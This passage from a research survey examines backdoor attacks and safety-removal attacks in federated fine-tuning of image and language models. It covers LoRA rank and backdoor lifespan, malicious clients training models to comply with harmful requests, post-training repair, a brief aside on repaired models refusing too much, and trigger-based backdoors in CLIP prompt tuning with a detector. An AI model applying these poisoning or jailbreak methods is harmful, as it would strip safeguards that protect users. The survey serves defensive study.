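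Vuillod and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for slower forgetting. The first is a map of the model's internal representations, in which similar pictures lie close together. At the end of the attack, pictures with the trigger formed a cluster near the attacker's class, both at rank 2 and under full fine-tuning. A thousand rounds later, the cluster remained at rank 2, but under full fine-tuning the pictures had moved back to their true classes.

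The second is the standard deviation of the parameter changes over every 50 rounds, which measures how far the parameters moved. After round 500 it was about 50 times lower at rank 2 than under full fine-tuning, and about ten times lower at rank 32. Versions with more movement lost the backdoor sooner. However, it is unclear whether the measure includes the frozen weights. If it does, the standard deviation would be about 32 times lower at rank 2 and nine times lower at rank 32 even if the trained parameters moved equally, because so few parameters are trainable. The reported gaps are not much larger. A better test would measure how much training by honest clients changes the product BA.

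Two further experiments fit the explanation. On a second architecture, the Swin Transformer, the order of the ranks by backdoor lifespan was the same. When Vuillod and colleagues also added adapters to the network's feed-forward layers, which multiplied the number of trained parameters by six, lifespans became shorter and closer to those under full fine-tuning. This suggests that the total number of trainable parameters, which the rank partly determines, affects how long a backdoor lasts.

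### The window also changes which attack looks best

With full fine-tuning and a 30-round window, A3FL reached a high ASR fastest and its backdoor lasted longest. Neurotoxin, which avoids the parameters that honest clients change most, and DBA, which splits the trigger among clients, did only slightly better than the plain red square. The ranking changed with 200 rounds, and DBA did particularly well because its clients had enough time to teach the model all the pieces of the trigger. Vuillod and colleagues conclude that A3FL has a reputation for durability because it is fast enough to finish within a short window.

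At rank 2 with 200 rounds, the order changed again, and both DBA and Neurotoxin faded sooner than the baseline. The paper also describes them as slower to take hold, but by its own figures they reached an ASR of 95% in rounds 51 and 52, slightly before the baseline did in round 53.

Neurotoxin's original experiments show a similar shift. With one set of trigger phrases, its backdoor lasted three times as long as the baseline's after a 40-round attack (54 rounds against 18), but only 9% longer after a 100-round attack (173 against 159). With the two other sets, the advantage also shrank but remained substantial. General statements about durability should therefore state how long the attack lasted. For instance, Zhu and colleagues write that conventional backdoors typically decay within 100 to 200 rounds, but the plain red square lasted far longer at rank 2, without any technique to make it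 durable.

### Resetting part of the adapter

If backdoors persist because the adapter changes too little, the server can force it to change. Vuillod and colleagues reset 1% of the LoRA parameters to their initial values every five rounds, choosing a different 1% each time, so every parameter was reset once in 500 rounds. Honest clients then retrained the reset parameters on clean data. The initial values came from PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that initializes B and A from the strongest directions of the pre-trained matrix instead of setting B to zero and A to random numbers.

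With the resets, the baseline backdoor disappeared within a few hundred rounds after a 200-round attack at rank 2. Without them, it was still present when the experiment ended. The resets changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They also shortened the life of the three other backdoors.

The paper describes the selection as 1% of the columns of B and 1% of the rows of A. At rank 2, B has only two columns and A only two rows, so 1% would be less than one column or row. The selection presumably runs along the long side of each matrix instead.

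The method changes only the global adapter, so the server does not have to inspect clients' updates, and the method should work with secure aggregation. The resets do not stop an attacker from planting the backdoor, and they do little against one who keeps taking part, because malicious clients also help to retrain the reset parameters. Vuillod and colleagues recommend combining a low rank, which slows the attack, with resets, which remove what remains of it. Resets both speed up relearning and delete part of the backdoor directly, so their success does not establish why low-rank backdoors persist.

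### Evidence from language models

Vuillod and colleagues tested only image models and left language models to future work. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the first half of their result, that a low rank makes a backdoor harder to plant. It studied a single organisation that fine-tunes a model on partly poisoned data.

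Their theory asks how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. Under full fine-tuning, a layer that receives the vectors h and h′ for the two examples contributes an amount proportional to their inner product, hᵀh′. With LoRA, B is zero at the start, so the first step changes only B, and the contribution becomes

(Ah)ᵀ(Ah′) = hᵀAᵀAh′.

The matrix AᵀA has a rank of at most r. If a trigger changes h only in directions that A maps to zero, the layer's adapter produces the same output for the poisoned example as for the clean one. A lower rank leaves more such directions, so the attacker has fewer usable triggers. The theory also predicts that a lower rank makes the adapter more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, such as randomly flipped labels.

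The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network in which these relations stay fixed during training, but A changes in practice. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is why one prediction failed. The variance of A's initial values had little effect on the damage from flipped labels.

The experiments used BERT-large, an older language model, on six classification tasks. The trigger was a short string of punctuation at the end of the text. LoRA at rank 8 resisted the backdoor better than full fine-tuning on most tasks, by up to 30%, and about equally well on one. Raising the rank from 4 towards 512 weakened this resistance. LoRA was less resistant than full fine-tuning to flipped labels, and its accuracy on film reviews fell markedly at ranks below 16. The learning rate also varied, and was ten times as high for low-rank LoRA as for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning.

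Liang and colleagues advise setting the rank as low as performance allows if backdoors are a concern. This agrees with the 30-round experiment but not with the 200-round one. Their study measured whether a model learned the backdoor, but not how long it lasted under further clean training. Their advice suits a short run that ends in deployment. In a federation that stays open for months, a low rank would delay a patient attacker by a few dozen rounds but might preserve the backdoor for hundreds.

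*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) offers a partial parallel to the other half of the result, slower forgetting. It considers a language model that already contains a backdoor, with an ASR above 95%, when clean fine-tuning begins. On film reviews, full fine-tuning with clean data reduced the ASR to between 9% and 78%, depending on the model and the trigger, while LoRA left it between 87% and 100%. On a test of grammatical acceptability, the ASR stayed at 98% or more with both methods, so full fine-tuning was not reliable either. Luong and Chen took these figures from an earlier paper and did not repeat the runs.

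They dispute that low rank is the main cause and blame the weakness of the update. Let σ₀ be the largest singular value of the pre-trained matrix, meaning the most by which it can stretch an input, and let σ be the same quantity for BA. For a simple linear classifier, they prove that multiplying BA by a factor s removes the backdoor's effect on an input if

s > (ρ₀/ρ) · (σ₀/σ).

Here ρ₀ measures how strongly the pre-trained weights push a triggered input towards the attacker's label. The term ρ, which must be positive, measures how strongly the adapter favours the correct label, minus any disturbance from the trigger. If ρ₀ and ρ are equal and the pre-trained matrix is 20 times as strong as the adapter, s must exceed 20. On a LLaMA model, the ASR stayed near its maximum as s increased and then dropped sharply, but very large values of s also reduced ordinary accuracy.

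Their remedy, RoRA, trains the adapter to rely less on the pre-trained weights and then scales it up. It reduced the ASR on film reviews to between 2% and 17%. These are the best results from several runs. They varied the rank only for RoRA, not for plain LoRA. RoRA worked well up to rank 32 and slightly less well at 64.

In Luong and Chen's experiments, the backdoor is in frozen weights that LoRA can counteract but not change. When malicious clients attack a LoRA federation, the backdoor is in the adapter, which honest clients continue to train. Luong and Chen's work therefore applies more directly to a federation that starts from a poisoned model, where switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA would make the inherited backdoor harder to remove.

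A backdoor can regain strength during clean training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) trained language-model agents with three and seven billion parameters outside any federation. Clean fine-tuning reduced the ASR of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 49% in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. Clean reinforcement learning then raised it by a few points. In another setting, the ASR of the larger model rose from 51% to 70% during this second stage. With a threshold of 60%, counting only until the ASR first fell below it would miss this recovery. The formula of Vuillod and colleagues would capture it because it uses the last round above the threshold.

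The evidence on language models in federated learning covers architecture but not LoRA rank. Zhang and colleagues found that after a 40-round attack, GPT-2 retained a backdoor much better than a smaller, older type of network. They suggest that backdoors are harder to erase from models with more capacity, although the attacks also differed in timing, starting in the first round for GPT-2 and after 2,000 rounds for the other network. Choe and colleagues also report that backdoors from their own attack, SDBA, lasted longer in GPT-2. A large model with a small adapter combines high capacity with few trainable parameters. If both effects carry over, backdoors in federated language models could last even longer than those in the image experiments. Testing this would require fine-tuning the same language model at several ranks with a long enough attack window.

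## Removing safety training from inside the federation, and restoring it

A backdoor has to tie one behaviour to one trigger without changing the model's other behaviour. Removing safety training is simpler, because the attacker wants the model to comply with every harmful request from any user.

### Why the updates look ordinary

Ye and colleagues, who first published their safety attack in June 2024, distinguish three kinds of training example: an ordinary request with a helpful answer, a harmful request with a refusal, and a harmful request with a compliant answer. Honest clients hold the first two kinds, while malicious clients hold only the third.

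A server may struggle to tell malicious updates from benign ones because complying with harmful requests is much the same skill as being helpful. A client that trains on instructions for making a sandwich and a client that trains on instructions for making a bomb both make the model more likely to begin with "Certainly!" and list the steps. In the traditional attack on an image classifier, by contrast, a malicious client labels cats as dogs, so its updates directly oppose those from every client with correct labels.

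Only the refusals in the honest data pull against a safety attack. As a simplification, let g be the direction in which compliant answers to harmful requests move the model and h the direction in which ordinary answers move it, both of length 1, and suppose that refusals move it along −g. An honest client whose data contains a share q of refusals then moves the model along (1 − q)h − qg. The inner product of this with the malicious direction g is

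(1 − q)c − q, with c = gᵀh,

which stays positive as long as q < c/(1 + c). If c is 0.5, honest and malicious updates point in broadly the same direction until a third of the honest client's examples are refusals.

Ye and colleagues looked for a difference between malicious and benign updates in a federation of ten clients with five datasets, two of them harmful. When they compared all the updates from round 100, those of the four malicious clients did not form a cluster. However, that was the last round, when their schedule had reduced the learning rate almost to zero, so the updates were probably small and noisy. *Safe-FedLLM* reaches the opposite conclusion, using a classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds of update. The attack may therefore be hard to detect only for a server that compares clients with one another and has no prior examples of malicious updates.

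### The first safety attack

In the main experiments, ten clients, three of them malicious, fine-tuned Llama2-7B for 100 rounds with LoRA at rank 32. The server sampled three clients per round, and each trained for ten steps on batches of 16 examples. Each client had 500 examples and made nearly ten passes over them on average.

The honest clients trained on conversations between real users and chatbots, from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The malicious clients trained on either BeaverTails, a public collection of answers that people have marked as safe or unsafe, or MaliciousGen, a set of harmful examples that Ye and colleagues generated with another language model.

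They then tested the finished model on AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful instructions, and used MD-Judge, a language model that classifies answers, to find the percentage of safe answers. They measured helpfulness with MT-1, a score from 1 to 10 on the opening questions of MT-Bench, a general test for chatbots.

| Honest data | Malicious data | MD-Judge, no attack → attack | MT-1, no attack → attack |
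|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.15 → 25.96 | 4.19 → 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 66.15 → 11.35 | 4.19 → 4.19 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.27 → 12.31 | 4.75 → 4.54 |
| WildChat | MaliciousGen | 43.27 → 5.78 | 4.75 → 4.40 |

With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the number of safe answers fell from 344 to 135 out of 520. The abstract's claim that the attack can "reduce safety rate by 70%" does not match these results. The four relative drops range from 61% to 87%, and the largest absolute drop is 54.80 percentage points, which the running text misreports as 52.50. A cruder measure, which searches for typical refusal phrases, also fell, from 82.88 to 49.81 with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, though the two measures often give different safety ratings for the same model.

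Helpfulness hardly changed with LMSYS-Chat and fell slightly with WildChat. An operator who tested only ordinary questions would have had little reason for suspicion.

The machine-written examples did more damage than the human-labelled ones in both federations. Two other language models produced harmful data that worked almost as well. The attack also succeeded in larger federations. With 30% of clients malicious, the safety score fell from 55.96 to 11.35 in a federation of 50 clients and from 54.62 to 9.42 in one of 100. A run with Mistral-7B instead of Llama2-7B gave a similar drop on the refusal-phrase measure, from 89.81 to 45.77.

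### What the model had to lose

The experiments used the pre-trained Llama2-7B, a base model, rather than the chat version, which its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests. Whatever the model learned about refusing came mostly from the honest clients' conversations, some of which contain a chatbot's refusal. "Losing alignment" therefore means that the model failed to learn to refuse during the federation, not that the malicious clients removed an existing safeguard.

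A test with programming data supports this reading. When Ye and colleagues replaced half of each honest client's LMSYS-Chat conversations with coding exercises, the safety score without an attack fell from 66.15 to 42.12. Under attack, it was 7.50. Even without malicious clients, the models gave unsafe answers to between a third and nearly three fifths of the harmful requests, so a careful operator would not release them without further safety training.

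*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) explains that work on alignment in federated learning usually assumes that clients provide safety examples themselves, because fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training however good it was initially.

Under this assumption, malicious clients can do harm both by adding compliant answers and by taking up a share of the average that could have gone to clients with refusals. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* illustrates the second effect, although its attack has the opposite aim of teaching the model to refuse questions on a topic the attacker chooses. When 20% of the clients were malicious, the model tended to become less safe and less helpful, which the paper attributes to the smaller share of safety data and ordinary examples.

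The experiments lack a useful control for the safety attack, which would replace the malicious clients with clients whose data contains neither refusals nor harmful answers. The test with programming data gives a rough idea of the effect such clients would have. Replacing half of the conversations in that test lowered the score by 24 points, so replacing 30% of them is unlikely to account for the drop of 40 to 55 points that the attack caused with LMSYS-Chat.

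### Attacking models that already refuse

In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) tested whether malicious clients can remove a model's safety training. They started from four chat models with between three and seven billion parameters, including LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A language model from OpenAI judged whether the models' answers to harmful requests were harmful, and the study calls the share that were the attack success rate (ASR). Before the federation began, the ASR was below 4%.

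Fifteen clients took part in every round. Honest clients trained on multiple-choice medical exam questions (MedQA) or math problems (MetaMathQA), and up to five malicious clients trained on the unsafe part of BeaverTails. Neither MedQA nor MetaMathQA is meant to teach refusals, so the honest clients did little to counteract the attack.

The study claims that PEFT itself makes the attack possible. It compared three PEFT methods: LoRA, (IA)³, which multiplies some of the model's internal signals by trained factors, and a method that retrains only the scaling factors in the normalisation layers. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, LoRA trains about 40 million parameters, (IA)³ about 600,000 and the third method about 300,000. The ASR exceeded 70% by round 20 in most cases with LoRA, and typically reached 40% to 60% with the other two methods.

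Li and colleagues conclude that LoRA is the most vulnerable of the three methods, but it was also the only one that reliably improved the models' accuracy on medical questions. All three used the same learning rate, so the two smaller methods may have been more resistant to harmful data simply because they learned less from any data. The study didn't compare these methods with full fine-tuning, so it can't show that PEFT makes the attack easier. It does show that an attacker needs to change very few parameters, since the normalisation factors make up only 0.004% of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

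The abstract's figure of "up to 80%" is roughly right for LoRA, but the result depended heavily on what the honest clients were learning. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct when three of the fifteen clients were malicious and the server used plain averaging. JailbreakBench is a second collection of harmful requests.

| Honest clients' data | ASR on AdvBench | ASR on JailbreakBench |
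|---|---|---|
| None (model before fine-tuning) | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Medical questions | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| Mathematics problems | 49.5% | 36.1% |
| Six clients with each | 77.5% | 77.4% |

Training on mathematics may not have protected the model's safeguards. It also reduced accuracy on medical questions from 56.9% to 26.2%, so some of the model's answers to harmful requests may have been too poor to count as harmful.

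The attack worked quickly and its effect lasted. In a separate experiment, three malicious clients took part only until round 5, when the ASR had reached up to 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench. Nine honest clients then trained on medical questions for about five more rounds, and the ASR hardly changed. The attack was fast partly because of the settings used. In the Llama2-7B experiments, the clients took 50 steps per round at a learning rate 20 times the initial one. The effect's persistence is easier to explain than a backdoor's, because exam questions give the model no practice in refusing, so honest training has no particular tendency to undo the damage. But five rounds are too few to compare its lifespan with the hundreds of rounds in the backdoor experiments.

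The same damage can occur without an attacker. *FedDetox* (2026) studies clients who unknowingly train on toxic material in their own data and send the server updates much like those of a malicious client.

### How the damage grows with the malicious share

*Safe-FedLLM* repeated the experiment of Ye and colleagues on two newer models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It used the same four combinations of data and the same numbers of clients, rounds and local steps, but a LoRA rank of 8 instead of 32. It also increased the number of malicious clients from none to five out of ten. The table gives the MD-Judge score, the percentage of safe answers.

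| Model | Honest data | Malicious data | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 75.77 | 20.77 | 14.81 | 7.31 | 7.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B | LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 75.77 | 15.96 | 12.31 | 10.77 | 6.54 |
| Llama3.1-8B | WildChat | BeaverTails | 53.85 | 10.58 | 7.88 | 6.54 | 5.00 |
| Llama3.1-8B | WildChat | MaliciousGen | 52.69 | 6.54 | 5.77 | 5.96 | 4.42 |
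| Qwen2.5-7B | LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 96.15 | 66.92 | 44.23 | 39.81 | 24.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 96.73 | 49.81 | 31.35 | 19.04 | 13.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildChat | BeaverTails | 95.00 | 51.92 | 37.69 | 23.46 | 14.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildChat | MaliciousGen | 95.77 | 32.31 | 26.35 | 25.58 | 15.38 |

Two malicious clients out of ten were enough to do most of the damage to Llama3.1-8B. On LMSYS-Chat with BeaverTails, they caused 55 of the 68 points the model lost when half the clients were malicious, so recruiting more added little. Qwen2.5-7B declined more gradually, losing 29 of an eventual 72 points with two malicious clients on the same data.

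Without malicious clients, the BeaverTails and MaliciousGen rows describe the same experiment, so the differences between them, at most 1.2 points, show roughly how much the results vary by chance. The slight increases in the table, such as from 7.31 to 7.69, are therefore not evidence that a larger malicious share ever makes a model safer.

The paper does not specify whether it used base or chat versions of the models. Both were probably base models, because their names lack the "Instruct" suffix that marks the chat versions. Yet after training on the same honest conversations, Qwen2.5-7B scored at least 95%, while Llama3.1-8B scored only between 53% and 76%. Qwen2.5-7B probably had much of its caution before the federation began, which may be why it resisted small malicious shares better.

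Ordinary quality tests would again not have revealed the attack. On LMSYS-Chat with BeaverTails, the MT-1 score of Llama3.1-8B even rose with the share of malicious clients, from 2.72 with none to 3.34 when they made up half the federation. That increase exceeds the 0.18 gap between the two runs without an attack, but it did not appear with WildChat.

In this series of experiments, the only figures for a single malicious client are in an appendix by Ye and colleagues, who used the refusal-phrase measure on Llama2-7B with WildChat and BeaverTails. The score was 79.04 without an attack, 54.81 with one malicious client out of ten, and 36.15 with two. It then stayed roughly level, at 38.65 with three and 34.04 with four. As with Llama3.1-8B, the first two malicious clients did most of the damage.

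Malicious clients could plausibly make up 10% or more of a small group of organisations, but that is far above the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. No experiment in the series tests a share close to 0.1%. *FedDetox* cites a result by Pathmanathan that poisoning 0.5% of the data can corrupt direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. That result does not establish whether such a small amount of poisoned data would also work in federated instruction tuning, where honest clients' updates dilute its effect.

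A low LoRA rank delayed backdoors in image models and might also slow a safety attack, but neither Ye and colleagues nor *Safe-FedLLM* varied the rank while keeping the model the same.

### Repairing the averaged model

Six robust aggregation rules did little against their attack, so Ye and colleagues propose leaving the clients' updates alone and repairing the model after training. After the last round, the server fine-tunes the averaged LoRA adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some pair harmful requests with refusals, and others pair ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model stays helpful.

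The server needs only the averaged model, so the method is compatible with secure aggregation. The server does not have to identify the malicious clients or detect whether there were any.

The examples can come from an existing dataset, another language model, or the attacked model itself. In the last case, the server adds a reminder to the prompt that the request is unsafe and an instruction to answer safely, then uses the answer for training without the reminder. This method works, which suggests that the attack changed the model's default behaviour but left it able to refuse when instructed. Each cell in the table gives the MD-Judge score, then MT-1.

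| Honest and malicious data | Attacked, no repair | Existing dataset | Another model | Attacked model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 25.96 / 4.14 | 44.23 / 4.11 | 84.23 / 4.23 | 72.88 / 3.73 |
| LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 11.35 / 4.19 | 34.32 / 4.19 | 83.08 / 4.18 | 72.69 / 3.89 |
| WildChat, BeaverTails | 12.31 / 4.54 | 17.50 / 4.85 | 82.12 / 4.33 | 57.69 / 4.39 |
| WildChat, MaliciousGen | 5.78 / 4.40 | 13.27 / 4.61 | 72.50 / 4.13 | 62.12 / 4.33 |

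Data from another model improved safety the most in every setting, and the existing dataset improved it the least. With WildChat, the existing dataset raised the safety score by no more than eight points, which would leave the model dangerous. But it preserved or improved helpfulness. The attacked model's own examples lowered helpfulness by 0.3 to 0.4 points with LMSYS-Chat. An operator without access to another model could still use these examples to recover most of the lost safety, but the model's answers would be somewhat worse.

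In all four settings, repairing the model with data from another model gave it a higher safety score than the same federation had reached without an attack. "Restore" is therefore slightly misleading, since the server adds safety training that the honest clients never provided. The same repair raised the safety score of an unattacked WildChat model from 43.27 to 74.62 and lowered its helpfulness from 4.75 to 4.24. The WildChat model that was attacked with BeaverTails data and then repaired scored 82.12 for safety. The attack is very unlikely to have improved the repair, so differences of seven or eight points between repaired models probably mean little.

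A server that starts from a base model needs a final round of safety training even if it trusts every client. The results support doing this after the federation ends, when clients cannot tamper with it. Clients who received the last global model can keep the unrepaired adapter, but a malicious client could have fine-tuned a private copy to comply with harmful requests anyway. The repair protects people who use the version the server releases. In a federation that never ends, the server would have to repeat the repair before each release.

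### The price of repair

Li and colleagues tested a similar remedy, which they call post-PEFT safety alignment, on their chat models. After the ordinary rounds on medical questions, three new clients took over for the last few rounds and trained on AI-written conversations designed to teach harmless behaviour. The ASR fell below 10%, close to its level before the attack.

According to their abstract, this "significantly sacrifices the model accuracy on the target task". In the results' example, however, the accuracy of LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on the target task, answering medical questions, fell by only up to 3%. Its accuracy fell by 20% on mathematics, which no client had been training on. Part of that decline had already happened during the medical training, but accuracy fell much more steeply during the repair.

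A loss of this size is still serious if users expect a general assistant. One likely cause is that the repair rounds contained only safety conversations, whereas Ye and colleagues mixed in ordinary requests. The high learning rate may also have contributed. Neither study varied these two choices separately, so the difference between their losses does not prove that ordinary examples solve the problem.

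Repair with data from another model raised the safety score from 7.50 to 87.88 and did no visible harm to coding ability. Of the 164 problems in the programming test, the model solved 24 (14.63%) before the repair and 29 (17.68%) after it, compared with 28 (17.07%) in the federation without an attack. However, the model solved so few problems before the repair that its score had little room to fall.

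Neither study measured whether a repaired model refuses too much. A model that refused every question containing the word "kill", including how to kill a computer process, could score very well on AdvBench, and MT-Bench might not contain enough such questions to reveal the problem. This would matter more to a hospital or a security company than to most users, because many of their legitimate questions sound dangerous. The repair would also work poorly against malicious clients who teach the model to refuse a particular topic, since extra refusal examples do not correct that behaviour and the ordinary examples may not include the topic.

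### Repair and hidden triggers

An attacker who expects a repair could combine a safety attack with a backdoor. Malicious clients would train the model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain a trigger. The jailbreak backdoors that Chen and colleagues tested with *FedGraph* were meant to do this but made the models more compliant in general. Ordinary repair would probably reduce that general compliance, because the harmful requests in the repair data elicit the bad behaviour, which training can then correct.

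A backdoor that worked as intended would leave the repair with much less to correct. The server does not know the trigger, so its refusal examples do not contain it. Without the trigger, the model already refuses, so training on these examples changes it little. The repair might still weaken the backdoor as a side effect of changing the adapter's parameters, but the training objective does not target it. The server might also see no need for a repair, since the model would already pass a test like AdvBench.

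Work from 2026 gives some reason for pessimism, although it concerns clean fine-tuning in general rather than training on refusals. The backdoors Luong and Chen describe mostly survived LoRA fine-tuning on clean film reviews, and those in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* partly survived clean training.

Repair after an attack by malicious clients may work better than in Luong and Chen's setting, because it trains the adapter that contains the backdoor. But the repair is short, and honest training at a low rank took hundreds of rounds to erase a well-established backdoor from an image model.

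Neither Ye and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested their repairs against a trigger, so the effect on a jailbreak backdoor is unknown. An experiment would have to plant a backdoor that responds only to a trigger, repair the model with examples that lack it, and measure compliance both with and without the trigger. It could also include the partial resets of Vuillod and colleagues, which alter the adapter whether or not the server knows the trigger. But those resets needed a few hundred rounds of honest training to work, much longer than a 500-step repair.

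## Backdoors in federated prompt tuning

Several groups have planted backdoors through federated prompt tuning, mainly in CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. A LoRA adapter gives an attacker tens of thousands to millions of numbers to manipulate. Clients in prompt tuning share only a few trained vectors, but much of the attack's effect comes from the frozen part of the model.

### How a few vectors steer CLIP

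CLIP consists of an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. Each encoder turns its input into a vector called an embedding, and training brought the embeddings of a picture and its caption close together. To classify a picture, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the class whose text embedding is most similar to the picture's.

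Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with trained vectors V. For a picture x and the class names c₁ … c_K, the probability of class i is

p(i | x) = exp(sim(f(x), g(V, cᵢ)) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(f(x), g(V, cⱼ)) / τ),

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and τ is a constant. In a federation, both encoders stay frozen. Clients train V on their own pictures, and the server averages the results. Four vectors of 512 numbers each come to 2,048 numbers.

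The model assigns a picture with the trigger, x*, to the attacker's class t if f(x*) is more similar to g(V, c_t) than to the text embedding of any other class. The attacker can use the trigger to move the picture's embedding and a poisoned V to move the text embeddings. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to its true class and 0.27 to the attacker's. If the trigger and the poisoned prompt each raise the similarity to the attacker's class by 0.02, neither changes the prediction alone, but together they do. A small τ makes the prediction confident despite the narrow lead. At τ = 0.01, a lead of 0.01 makes the attacker's class 2.7 times as likely as the true one, and a lead of 0.03 makes it 20 times as likely.

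Freezing the encoders helps the attacker. Anyone can download CLIP and measure how a trigger changes its image encoder's output, and honest clients cannot alter that effect because they never train the encoder.

### From fixed triggers to tailored ones

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2022) ran the first test of such a backdoor in *FedPrompt*. Ten clients trained 20 prompt vectors for text classifiers such as BERT, and the malicious clients added a trigger word to some of their texts and changed the labels. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed low, and the paper concluded that federated prompt tuning was robust. But the attackers had chosen the trigger word in advance, without considering how the frozen model would react to it.

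*BadCLIP* (2023) instead tailored the trigger to CLIP, in a setting where a single party trains the prompt. *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) and *BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) brought tailored triggers into federated training. Each claims the first backdoor attack of this kind, but given the earlier work on text classifiers, that claim can only apply to models that combine images and text. Both use faint noise across the whole picture as the trigger and count an attack as successful if the model assigns a picture containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

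The table shows accuracy on ordinary pictures without and with the attack, followed by the ASR, which Khan and colleagues call backdoor accuracy. All figures are percentages for plain averaging with a vision transformer as the image encoder. The BadPromptFL figures are for clients with similar data.

| Dataset | BadPromptFL: accuracy | BadPromptFL: ASR | SABRE-FL: accuracy | SABRE-FL: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
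| Caltech-101 (objects) | 95.94 → 95.94 | 92.17 | – | – |
| FGVC Aircraft | 42.78 → 43.29 | 85.54 | 32.3 → 32.8 | 93.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 82.15 → 82.27 | 83.36 | – | – |
| Oxford Pets | 93.68 → 92.97 | 63.26 | 94.5 → 94.2 | 16.3 |
| Oxford Flowers | 97.85 → 97.12 | 83.48 | 80.9 → 77.9 | 41.7 |
| EuroSAT (land use) | 82.27 → 82.26 | 97.49 | – | – |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 85.62 → 85.54 | 90.35 | – | – |
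| DTD (textures) | 74.17 → 73.05 | 67.38 | 65.2 → 65.6 | 34.8 |
| Food-101 | – | – | 90.7 → 90.0 | 20.6 |

Accuracy hardly changed in most cases, but the two attacks differed in strength. In BadPromptFL, the malicious clients secretly agree on one trigger, and the limit on the noise is about twice as high as in SABRE-FL. Each malicious client in SABRE-FL has its own trigger, so their updates may reinforce one another less.

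The number of attackers probably matters too, but neither paper describes it fully. Khan and colleagues made 25% of the clients malicious, apparently two out of eight. With 32 clients, the ASR was similar or higher on most datasets. Zhang and colleagues do not state the malicious share behind their main results, and they mention 20 clients only when illustrating how they distributed the data. In a separate test on four datasets, they varied the malicious share from 10% to 40%, and the ASR approached 100% in most cases once the share exceeded 20%. All clients took part in each of the 100 rounds, and the backdoor took hold within the first 10 to 20.

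Individual results are uncertain. On Oxford Pets, Khan and colleagues measured an ASR of 27.3% with the noise at half strength and 6.0% at double strength, the opposite of the expected trend. In BadPromptFL, the figures for clients with different classes of data contain evident errors. The text gives a drop in accuracy on Oxford Flowers from 64.5% to 61.1%, but those values belong to the textures dataset. The ASR in these runs ranged from 68% to nearly 100% with the vision transformer.

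Zhang and colleagues also tested several defences. A variant of Krum, which keeps updates that lie close together, left the attack success rate above 80% on all five datasets. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients with similar updates, lowered it to below 2% on three datasets with a second image encoder, but accuracy fell to roughly what CLIP achieves without any tuning.

### A detector that reads image embeddings

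Besides their attack, Khan and colleagues propose a four-step defence, also called SABRE-FL. It relies on the fact that even a trigger invisible to people must shift the image's embedding for the attack to work.

1. Before the federation starts, the server takes a public image collection, Caltech-101, and adds triggers to some of the pictures. It runs all of them through CLIP's image encoder and labels the embeddings as clean or poisoned.
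2. The server trains a small two-layer network on these examples to tell the two kinds apart.
3. In each round, every client sends embeddings of its training pictures along with its prompt. The network marks each embedding as clean (0) or poisoned (1), and the client's score is the average of these marks.
4. The server excludes the m clients with the highest scores, where m is the number of malicious clients it expects, and averages the other prompts.

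The next table compares the ASR, in percent, under this defence and under two that examine only the updates. The median defence takes the middle of the clients' values for each number in the prompt, while FLAME groups the updates, discards suspicious ones, scales down the rest and adds noise.

| Dataset | Plain averaging | Median | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | 41.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
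| Oxford Pets | 16.3 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| DTD | 34.8 | 28.1 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 93.9 | 79.4 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Food-101 | 20.6 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

SABRE-FL did best on every dataset, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same. But FLAME came within four percentage points of SABRE-FL on every dataset except Aircraft, and it doesn't require any embeddings from clients.

The paper gives only one measure of the detector's errors, an accuracy of over 90% on new datasets. It does not separate false alarms from missed poison or give either rate for whole clients. If the detector misjudged a tenth of clean pictures and a tenth of poisoned ones, an honest client would score about 0.10 and a client with half its pictures poisoned about 0.50, so the server could easily distinguish them. A client that poisoned only 5% of its pictures would score 0.14. If each client sends 100 embeddings,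 chance alone typically moves an honest client's score by 0.03, so the server would often exclude the wrong client, although so little poison might not plant a backdoor.

The server also has to guess m. If it guesses too high, it excludes some honest clients, but this did little harm in the tests. If it guesses too low, some malicious clients remain. On the textures dataset, the ASR was 11.3% with one malicious client remaining and 25.5% with four.

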